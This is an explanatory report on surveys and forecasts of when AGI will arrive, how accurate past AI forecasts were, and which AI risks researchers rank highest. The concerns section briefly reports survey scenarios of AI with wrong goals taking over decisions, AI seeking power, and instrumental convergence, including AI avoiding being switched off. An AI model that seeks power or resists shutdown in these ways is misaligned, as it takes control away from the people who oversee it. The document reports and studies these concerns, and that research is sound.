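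| AI Impacts 2024, HLMI and FAOL | 2042 and 2098 | Same kind | Same | Different |
| Safety leaders and Metaculus, February 2026 | 2033 and 2033 | Different | Same | Different |
| Safety leaders and AI Impacts 2024, FAOL | 2033 and 2098 | Different | Different | Similar |
| Safety leaders and Cybernews | 2033 and 2029 to 2031 | Different | Different | Different |

The AI Impacts surveys isolate the effect of when researchers are asked fairly well, because each round puts nearly the same questions to the same kind of researcher. Sarma and colleagues note that forecast dates have moved earlier under several definitions of AGI, though by very different amounts, so the shift toward earlier dates doesn't depend on any one definition.

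Those surveys also isolate the effect of the definition, because the group assigns its questions at random within a round. But job questions come before the FAOL question, so the 56-year gap reflects wording and context as well as the definition.

No comparison in the table isolates the effect of who was asked. The closest is between the safety leaders and AI Impacts' FAOL respondents, who answered very similarly worded questions. Their dates are 65 years apart, but the safety leaders answered 14 months later. The FAOL date had moved 18 years earlier in the 14 months before the FAOL respondents answered. Another move of that size would bring it from 2098 to about 2080, still leaving a gap of 47 years.

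Some of the remaining gap must come from the difference between all occupations and 90% of them. Someone who thinks machines will never replace a few kinds of worker could still expect machines to do nine jobs in ten within a decade. The method of combining answers also matters, because the organizers reported a median and AI Impacts reported an averaged curve.

Readers of the safety leaders' results have disagreed about which cause is largest. One argued that replacing "all" with "90%" made the answers vary far less, because it turned a vague question into a practical one. Another thought the difference came mostly from the choice of people. To decide between these explanations, somebody would have to ask a sample of published researchers the 90% question in the same month.

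Doubts about current methods have probably faded to some extent, given the results of the past year and a half, but the difference between the 76% in AAAI's poll and the 52.4% in Cybernews's can't measure by how much. The two polls reached different people at different times and asked different questions. Someone who thinks AGI needs more than scaling, but only a series of modest improvements, would be counted in AAAI's 76% but not in Cybernews's 52.4%. Cybernews also offered a middle answer, that current methods might be enough, and about a quarter of its respondents chose it.

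### Whether safety work selects for early dates

Critics of polls like the one at the summit argue that the respondents' profession determines the answer, because people who think AGI is far off seldom go into safety work. Researchers who worry about AI but don't think AGI is close tend to work on AI's current harms and call themselves AI ethicists, so they are unlikely to attend a meeting on existential security.

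Suppose half of all AI researchers, if asked the safety leaders' question, would give AGI an even chance by 2035. For selection alone to raise that share to the 73% found among the safety leaders, researchers with such early dates would have to be 2.7 times as likely as the others to become safety leaders. If only a fifth of researchers held this view, they would have to be about 11 times as likely. Even the larger ratio is believable, because so few people do this work. For example, it would hold if 11 in every 10,000 researchers with early dates became safety leaders, compared with one in every 10,000 of the others.

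Selection could therefore explain the whole result, but it may not. People who work on safety also spend more time studying the evidence about timelines, and some may have arrived at early dates that way, while others may have picked them up from colleagues. One critic complained that the organizers had invited people who already shared a set of ideas, shown them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. The organizers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but accepted that an event about existential risk draws people who worry about it.

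The dates from other groups are some evidence against a large effect. In February 2026 the Metaculus forecast had the same central year as the safety leaders and a slightly earlier 25% year. The Cybernews respondents, who mostly had no special connection to safety, gave earlier dates than the safety leaders. If safety work attracted only people with extreme timelines, its leaders should have given the earliest dates. However, the safety leaders' definition was harder to meet than Cybernews's because it included physical jobs, and the Metaculus crowd may have its own bias toward early dates.

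The safety leaders' individual answers don't resolve the question either. Those who gave earlier dates tended to see more danger, but the correlation was only −0.25, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a sample of 59. The sample may also hide a link between early dates and worry that exists among researchers in general. Somebody who expects AGI late would probably attend such a summit only if they were unusually worried about it, so people with late dates and little worry would be missing.

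Academic polls also have a selection problem, but in the opposite direction. A researcher who thinks current methods will produce AGI within five years has a strong reason to join a company scaling them up, where AI Impacts is less likely to reach them. University researchers often work on alternatives to those methods, and their research matters more if scaling fails. Two-thirds of AAAI's respondents were mainly at universities, so some of the doubt in that poll may reflect who stayed in academia.

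None of these three polls followed people over time, so they can't measure the effect of profession. To do that, researchers would have to record what students expect before they choose a field, then compare those who go into safety with those who don't.

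## Forecasting panels, and how past forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute has questioned the same experts repeatedly since the summer of 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which makes it possible to track how their views change. Some of the questions come due within a year or two, so outsiders can check those answers against events.

### Who sits on the panel and what they answer

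LEAP will run for three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and its members receive new questions roughly once a month. Sixty superforecasters and more than 330 experts take part, as the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains. Some of the superforecasters earned that title in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. Participants also explain their reasoning, and Murphy and colleagues analyzed 1.7 million words of these explanations.

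The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025, of whom 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. Most were not computer scientists, so the "median expert" could easily be an economist or a policy analyst. Open Philanthropy granted $1,071,000 over two years for the panel through its program on risks from advanced AI (*Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*).

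Short-range questions resolve on outside facts, such as the best score on a test by a given day. For vaguer events the panel is the judge, and this caused a mistake in the first report. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked members what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. It then reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected to this. A member who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 30% of her colleagues to call it slow, would enter 70% for moderate even though her own probability is 100%. The critic also thought that even the slow scenario assumed very fast progress. The institute later revised its report.

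The AGI question avoids the mistake by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The answer is still a forecast of the panel's opinion, which may lag behind AGI's arrival.

### The forecasts of spring 2026

In the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel's median year for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, but the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

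Without that assumption, the experts' probability of AGI is roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It would reach 50% in about 2057 if it rose steadily between 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters' probability is about 40% by 2047.

The same wave repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Answers used a scale on which level 7 is the technology of a decade, like credit cards, and level 8 is the technology of a century, like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The answers of 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier ones, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level. The Forecasting Research Institute has not published earlier answers to the AGI question to compare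 with 2050.

### Metaculus since 2020

Forecasts on Metaculus have moved much further. The site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent answers, and anyone can take part, so the median can change because people revise their forecasts or because different people join.

Both of Metaculus's AGI questions date from 2020. Sarma and colleagues describe forecasts of AGI's arrival falling from 50 years away (2070, counting from 2020) to five, even for the stronger question, which requires robotic manipulation. The forecast for the stronger question was 2033 in February 2026 and October 2032 on 26 July 2026, with about 1,900 forecasters. On the July date, the forecast for the weaker question was August 2028, with about 1,800 forecasters.

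The forecast for the stronger question is therefore nearly four decades earlier than in 2020, and the expected wait has fallen from 50 years to about six. Most of that change came before 2025. Individual forecasters also moved on the weaker question. In 2020, Eli Lifland, now of the AI Futures Project, gave a median of 2041, 13 years later than the crowd's forecast as of July 2026.

### Four milestones at the AI Futures Project

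The AI Futures Project publishes an unusually detailed record of its changing forecasts, but the record is easy to misread because the group forecasts several events:

- An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the best human researchers and no AI.
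- A "top-expert-dominating" AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI.
- Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people, and comes last.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible future month by month. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's pace was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The year 2027 was only the most likely single year, which comes well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as these do.

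Several newspaper articles, including one in *The Guardian*, missed this distinction when the group published a new model around the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that they compared the old most likely year with the new model's median-based date. They also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's AGI median actually moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

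The table lists the coding milestone and AGI separately. Each entry is a median, and the AGI dates for April 2026 are calculated from the group's statement that these dates had shifted earlier by about 1.5 years.

| Forecast made | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 (a slightly harder version) | 2028 | 2031 |
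| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – | – |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the earlier dates forecast in April mainly to METR's measurements. Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every 5.5 months, and cut this to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need to complete, with 80% success, tasks that take a person three years. He reduced this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

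In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI now makes them u times as fast, an automated coder would make them U times as fast, and the gain above 1 doubles every d months, the wait in months is

d × log<sub>2</sub>((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20, which together give 21 months, or May 2028. His published median is earlier because the group's full model also includes AI accelerating its own development, and because he gave other methods some weight.

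The result depends heavily on the present speed-up, which nobody has measured well. An Anthropic staff survey put it at 4x, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. A METR experiment found a speed-up of between 1.04x and 1.2x, although METR thought its figure was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. A speed-up of 1.2x would delay the date to about May 2029. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that the programming, revenue and task-length methods gave similar dates, but the group concedes it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views.

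The August forecasts are also explicitly conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, which the earlier ones had left unclear. If governments or companies slow development down, AGI could arrive much later without the forecasts being wrong.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, explain why, in November, the group moved its forecast to 2027. That forecast is for a superhuman AI researcher, so it isn't comparable with Kokotajlo's "around 2030" from a year before, which was for AGI. In August he had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his forecast for that milestone moved by perhaps a year or two. The group's members now give AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In an interview reported in Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence about a 50% chance of arriving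 by 2029.

The November date rests partly on simple extrapolations, most of which point to the second half of 2027 or mid-2028. The group also ran its full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, the figure it inferred from METR's report. The median date for a superhuman researcher in those futures was February 2027. METR was very uncertain about the acceleration, so this result is uncertain too.

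### Who was too slow and who was too fast

Some forecasts from the 2016 AI Impacts survey can now be checked. Respondents expected AI to translate languages as well as an amateur by 2024, which was about right, and to write good high-school essays by 2026, which chatbots could do by about 2023. They expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. Models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and now work on open research problems, so that forecast looks decades too late.

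They were too optimistic about robots. The median forecast was that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker within about six years, or by 2022. In his debate with Kokotajlo in November 2026, Ege Erdil still expected robots to reach roughly human speed at folding laundry the following year.

PatrickL, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, scored the survey's predictions in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The survey's median forecasts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if respondents had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had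 expected everything correspondingly sooner. Up to early 2023, the researchers' forecasts showed no clear bias in either direction, but they were only slightly more accurate than answering 50% every time.

Later surveys put some abilities years away when they had almost arrived. 80,000 Hours has pointed out that in 2022, researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs by around 2027. In 2023 they expected it by 2025, although the best models could arguably do it already. Respondents who don't use the newest systems can be wrong about what AI can already do.

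Professional forecasters did worse on mathematics. In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. He reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that their central forecast for June 2022 was 12.7% and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they predicted 57.1% and the score was 67.5%. Lifland wrote at the time that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on both tests, and he moved his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to about 2050.

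In a tournament with 169 participants that ended in October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters expected this in 2035, and specialists in 2030. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did it in July 2025, scoring 35 out of 42. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute found that superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and specialists 8.6%. Across four AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

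The people with the best record at forecasting in general were the most surprised by AI, probably because of their method. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust only modestly for the details of the case. This works well for elections and wars, but it leads them to underestimate a technology whose rate of progress is unusual.

LEAP has repeated the pattern on a smaller scale. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* introduces a wave of questions about how AI may affect AI research. One concerned LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems. When it appeared in June 2025, no model solved any of its hardest problems. Results have since outpaced most of the panel's forecasts.

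The spring 2026 wave suggests why. Panelists forecast the longest software task, by METR's measure, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Before the survey closed, Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is the average pace since 2019 but less than half as fast as METR's estimate since 2024. Most experts seem to have assumed the slower, longer-term rate.

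In their longer forecast, the experts expect much slower progress still. The median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. To rise from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, task length would have to double only about every three years. If it doubled every seven months instead, as it did before, it would pass eight hours in about September 2027. On this question, superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, with a forecast of 2028, while the public said 2037.

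The panel's forecast for the Millennium Prize Problems is harder to judge. Six of these seven famous mathematics problems were still unsolved in 2025, and the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is among them, and if the proof by Claude and Levent Alpöge stands, this happened about 14 years before that deadline. An early success doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong, and judging it would require knowing what chance the experts gave to a solution by 2026.

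Even people who follow AI full time have underestimated its progress in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews predictions they made in mid-January. By early March, their prediction for METR's 50% measure already looked clearly too conservative.

AI 2027 predicted faster progress than has occurred, according to the AI Futures Project, which wrote it. In April 2026 the group estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August it put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and how it combined them. It had dropped some older predictions from the August calculation, so the increase may not be entirely due to faster progress. At 75%, a development that the scenario puts 12 months after publication would take 16 months. The group thought the scenario's early-2026 chapter on automated coding had been accurate, but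 China had not merged its AI projects under state control, and AI had become less of a public issue than predicted.

In November, the group estimated that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even under its most aggressive model, this outcome had less than a 4% chance. So if METR's estimate is right, the same people forecast too fast a pace for 2025 and too slow a pace for late 2026. FutureSearch (2025), which contributed to the original timeline forecast, had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the others expected. That forecast now looks too slow, although it hasn't been proven wrong yet.

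Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" forecast the years ahead, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged it a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. That assessment came from one of his co-authors on AI 2027, but the essay is public and appeared before ChatGPT.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH by June 2022, paid forecasters | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
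| Olympiad gold, superforecasters | 2022 | 2035 | 2025 | Ten years too slow |
| Olympiad gold, specialists | 2022 | 2030 | 2025 | Five years too slow |
| Laundry folding, published researchers | 2016 | About 2022 | Not by November 2026 | At least four years too fast |
| Pace of events, AI 2027 | 2025 | 100% | 70% to 90% by August 2026 | Too fast |

The errors varied by subject as well as by forecaster. Nearly all the groups underestimated how quickly models would improve at mathematics and programming. The forecasts that predicted events too early were mostly about robots or how companies, governments and the public would respond to AI. Company leaders' predictions about AI in the workplace whose deadlines have passed follow the same pattern.

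### Ninety-five older predictions

Forecasts of human-level AI go back to 1950, so some expired long ago. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern as those whose dates had not yet passed, so there was little reason to think the forecasters of 2012 were doing better than their predecessors.

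Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which the writer Kevin Kelly named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict a welcome technology will arrive just before they die, so that they will live to see it. For each prediction, Armstrong and Sotala compared the forecast date with its author's expected year of death. The differences would cluster around zero if the law were true, but they were widely scattered, and the two researchers found no support for the law. Many people did predict AI within their lifetimes, but so would any 40-year-old who expected it in 20 years, whatever their motives.

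Armstrong and Sotala also reported in the paper that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, and writers often cited this as proof that expertise is useless for such forecasts. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that the result came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

Several current forecasts still fall within the old range of 15 to 25 years. The AI Impacts respondents of December 2024 put HLMI 18 years away, and LEAP's experts put AGI 24 years away. If forecasters were saying "about 20 years" only out of habit, their predicted date would move a year later every year. The AI Impacts date has instead moved 19 years earlier since 2016, and Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from late 2022 to January 2025, so forecasters today are at least responding to something other than habit.

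### From test scores to AGI

Past forecasting errors may not justify moving the AGI dates earlier, for example from 2047 to 2031. Superforecasters were ten years too late on a 13-year forecast, but the errors on mathematics came from questions with a clear target. Olympiad problems have answers that a program can learn from and a jury can mark, and companies worked hard to solve them. AGI also requires abilities that nobody has turned into a test, and progress on those may be slower.

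Turning a measurement into an AGI date also requires a guess about how high the score must be, so someone could predict METR's measurements perfectly for the next five years and still be wrong about AGI by a decade. Kokotajlo cut the task length he required from three years to one based on his impression of a single model. At his estimated doubling rate, that change moves the date about six months earlier. The AI Futures Project says it isn't clear that any finite task length would be enough for an automated coder.

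How far ahead a forecast looks also matters. In superforecasters' best-known result, they judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Their median date for AGI is about 25 times as far away as those 300 days. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarizes a more encouraging study of about a million resolved questions on forecasting platforms, which found that events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied. However, forecasts on some highly consequential subjects showed a systematic bias, and the study's forecasts looked ahead by hours to years, not decades.

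Forecasters' track records can't settle who is right about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who saw a high risk from AI and those who saw a low risk were about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by 2025. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to calibrate its methods, and note that leading tests often become useless within two years because models reach the maximum score. A question about a test score can therefore stop being useful before it reveals much about forecasters' accuracy.

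There is good reason to distrust LEAP's expectation that AI will not be able to do eight-hour software tasks until 2030, because the panel has underestimated progress on closely related questions. There is less reason to move the panel's AGI date by any particular number of years, since that date also depends on AI's ability to do jobs for which there is no comparable series of measurements.

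## Which concerns researchers rank highest in surveys

Several groups that poll AI researchers on when artificial general intelligence will arrive also ask what worries them about AI. In most results, more researchers worry about what people will do with AI than about AI escaping human control. The size of the gap depends heavily on whether researchers rate each danger separately, choose one from a list, or answer in their own words.

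### Eleven scenarios, rated one at a time

In 2023 AI Impacts showed 1,345 researchers eleven scenarios for how AI might go wrong and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The table gives the share who answered "substantial" or "extreme". The 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues, and the December 2024 figures come from Portfolio. The second column groups the scenarios by cause, which is an interpretation because AI Impacts didn't group them that way.

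| Scenario | Source of the harm | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | Human misuse | 86% | 83% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | Unclear | 79% | 77% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | Human misuse | 73% | 69% to 72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | Human misuse | 73% | 69% to 72% |
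| AI worsens economic inequality | Economic effects | 71% | 69% to 72% |
| AI with the wrong goals causes a catastrophe or takes over decisions (two scenarios) | Loss of control | Over 30% each | 46% and 43% |

The other four scenarios were biased AI making injustice worse, people spending less time with one another, automation leaving most people without economic power, and automation leaving most people without meaning in their lives. In 2023, more than 30% of respondents thought each of the eleven scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern.

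The order depends partly on which answers count. If only "extreme" answers count, the engineered-virus scenario falls from joint third to fifth in 2023, behind authoritarian control and inequality. Catastrophe from badly set goals then ranks seventh, ahead of both automation scenarios.

Grace and colleagues point out that respondents may have found a scenario concerning because they thought it likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and the answers don't show which. False information was already spreading in 2023, so its likelihood was not in doubt. Many respondents doubted one premise of the loss-of-control scenarios, that AI systems would seek power. When AI Impacts asked which of eleven traits advanced AI systems would have in 2043, the median respondent gave at least an even chance to every trait except "take actions to attain power".

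Suppose a researcher thinks a flood of deepfakes is certain and sees a 5% chance of a catastrophe a thousand times as bad. She will rank the deepfakes first if she considers only likelihood, but if she multiplies likelihood by severity, the catastrophe should worry her fifty times as much.

The more recent *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts from around the world rate the probability and severity of 24 risks separately. This was a Delphi study, conducted in late 2025, in which experts answered over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralization of power, and false information. False information is still among the top five, but competition between developers was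 not one of AI Impacts' eleven scenarios. AI Impacts offered an "other" option, but only 115 people used it.

The AI Impacts percentages also don't show which concern respondents would rank first. The 2023 shares for the top five scenarios add up to 382%, so the average respondent rated nearly four of the five as deserving substantial or extreme concern. Most people who worry about loss of control also worry about misuse. In 2024, 83% were seriously concerned about false information and 43% about the lower-rated of the two loss-of-control scenarios. At least 26% were therefore concerned about both, which is more than half of the 43%.

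### The probability of extinction or something as bad

Newspapers most often quote a different set of answers. AI Impacts asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and in 2023 it gave each respondent one of three wordings of this question. In a broader question, it asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The medians and means come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

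| What respondents judged in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| HLMI has an "extremely bad" impact | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

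The answers are not fully consistent. Respondents asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about extinction from AI in general. But the first can't be more probable than the second, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so the gap is more likely to come from the wording than from a difference between the groups. A specific cause may be easier to imagine.

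Respondents' average estimate for the worst outcome was lowest when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes. They were also asked to assume that HLMI will exist, which should have raised the estimate, since AI is more dangerous if it becomes that capable. A likely explanation is that they had to weigh the worst outcome against four others, whereas in the direct questions they considered only extinction.

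The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 15% and 60%, the median is 5% but the mean is 16.6%. These are close to the actual figures for the general wording. Opinions are so spread out that neither figure describes a typical researcher well.

In December 2024, respondents who saw the general wording gave a mean answer of 18.3% and a median of 10%, double the 2023 median. Across all three wordings, the 1,489 respondents averaged 18.2%, with 51% answering at least 10% and 26% answering at least 25%. If those below 10% averaged 3% and those between 10% and 25% averaged 13%, the most worried quarter must have averaged about 52% and accounted for nearly three-quarters of the overall mean.

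The doubling of the median overstates the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their minds. Weighted by the number of answers, the three wordings used in 2023 give a combined mean of about 16.6%, with about 47% of respondents answering 10% or more. Between the two surveys, the mean rose by less than two points, and the share answering at least 10% rose by about four points.

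Researchers have not become steadily more worried as their AGI dates have moved closer. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median probability stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016.

In January 2024, many headlines announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The headlines omitted that the question also covered people permanently losing power over their future without dying out. They also presented the median of widely varying answers as a shared opinion. The 5% figure doesn't depend on inexperienced respondents, though. In 2023, 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely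 bad outcome, compared with 56.3% of those whose work had more than 10,000 citations. The share was lower, at 48%, among people with at least 20 years in their field.

People with more practice at estimating probabilities are less worried. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr, a Greek business site, reports the medians in its version of a Bloomberg article.

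| Deadline | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from AI Impacts because the outcomes differ. Killing a tenth of humanity is a much lower bar than extinction, but humans could permanently lose power without anyone dying. Both groups place more than half of this century's risk after 2050. That fits the experts' view that AGI, if it comes this century, is as likely to arrive after 2050 as before.

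The forecasters' probabilities roughly doubled when the institute told them to assume rapid progress. LEAP has underestimated progress on several of the tests that can be checked so far. If AI keeps improving faster than the panelists expect, their own reasoning implies a risk somewhat above the published medians. The probabilities cover more than runaway AI, since panelists named engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation as possible causes, along with AI turning against people. One of the less worried participants thought deaths on that scale would most plausibly involve human decisions, with AI as a secondary factor.

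The experts in the Delphi study sound far more alarmed. They judged that, if development continues as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each have more than a 10% chance of producing a catastrophe by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than

1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup> ≈ 85%

The risks surely aren't independent, because a race between companies could make several of them worse at once. Even so, the contrast with LEAP's 0.3% by 2030 is striking, probably mostly because of the definition. In the study, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, while a severe cyberattack might cost $100 billion without killing anyone.

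### Why the same people are hopeful and worried

In 2023, 68% of AI Impacts' respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. This group made up about a third of all respondents and more than half of those who saw a risk that high. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. AI Impacts concludes that there are few confident optimists or pessimists.

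Researchers can consistently be optimistic about AI and still worry about extinction. A researcher might put the chance of good outcomes at 60%, a neutral outcome at 20%, moderately bad ones at 12% and extinction at 8%. The survey would count her as an optimist, though people would not accept an 8% chance of a bridge collapsing. Her hope and fear can both come from the belief that machines able to do everything better than people would change the world enormously. Someone who expects AI to be a modest technology has less reason for either.

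Other surveys have found the same mixture of optimism and concern. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped people by how they perceived risks and benefits, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The largest group of scientists, 40.9%, thought both were high, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4.4% of the public. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 48.5% of the 103 researchers expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good and 29.1% expected it to be bad, according to Playtech. Yet 63.7% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

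Experts and the public differ much more about the benefits of AI than about its dangers. In a 2025 report by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, 56% of 1,013 AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. But both groups wanted more regulation. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of people in a national survey of the British public.

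Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The experts fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent people may be unable to control. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off.

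Field also found that the experts who worried least were the least familiar with such concepts. Their unfamiliarity could explain their lack of concern, or they could have had little reason to learn the concepts because they found the subject unconvincing. A single survey can't show which came first. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of researchers thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were themselves due, almost entirely or to a large extent, to misunderstandings of AI research.

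### How the form of the question changes the ranking

"Visions, Values, Voices", a survey from University College London, asked the same people questions in two formats, which allows a direct comparison of the formats. In June and July 2024 the team invited 99,516 authors of AI-related preprints and analyzed 4,260 responses. The sample is broader than AI Impacts' and includes scientists who only apply AI in their own field and social scientists who study AI. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but only 5.3% of those invited finished it.

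First, respondents could tick any number of possible negative effects on a list the team took from a survey of the British public. Researchers and the public had the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

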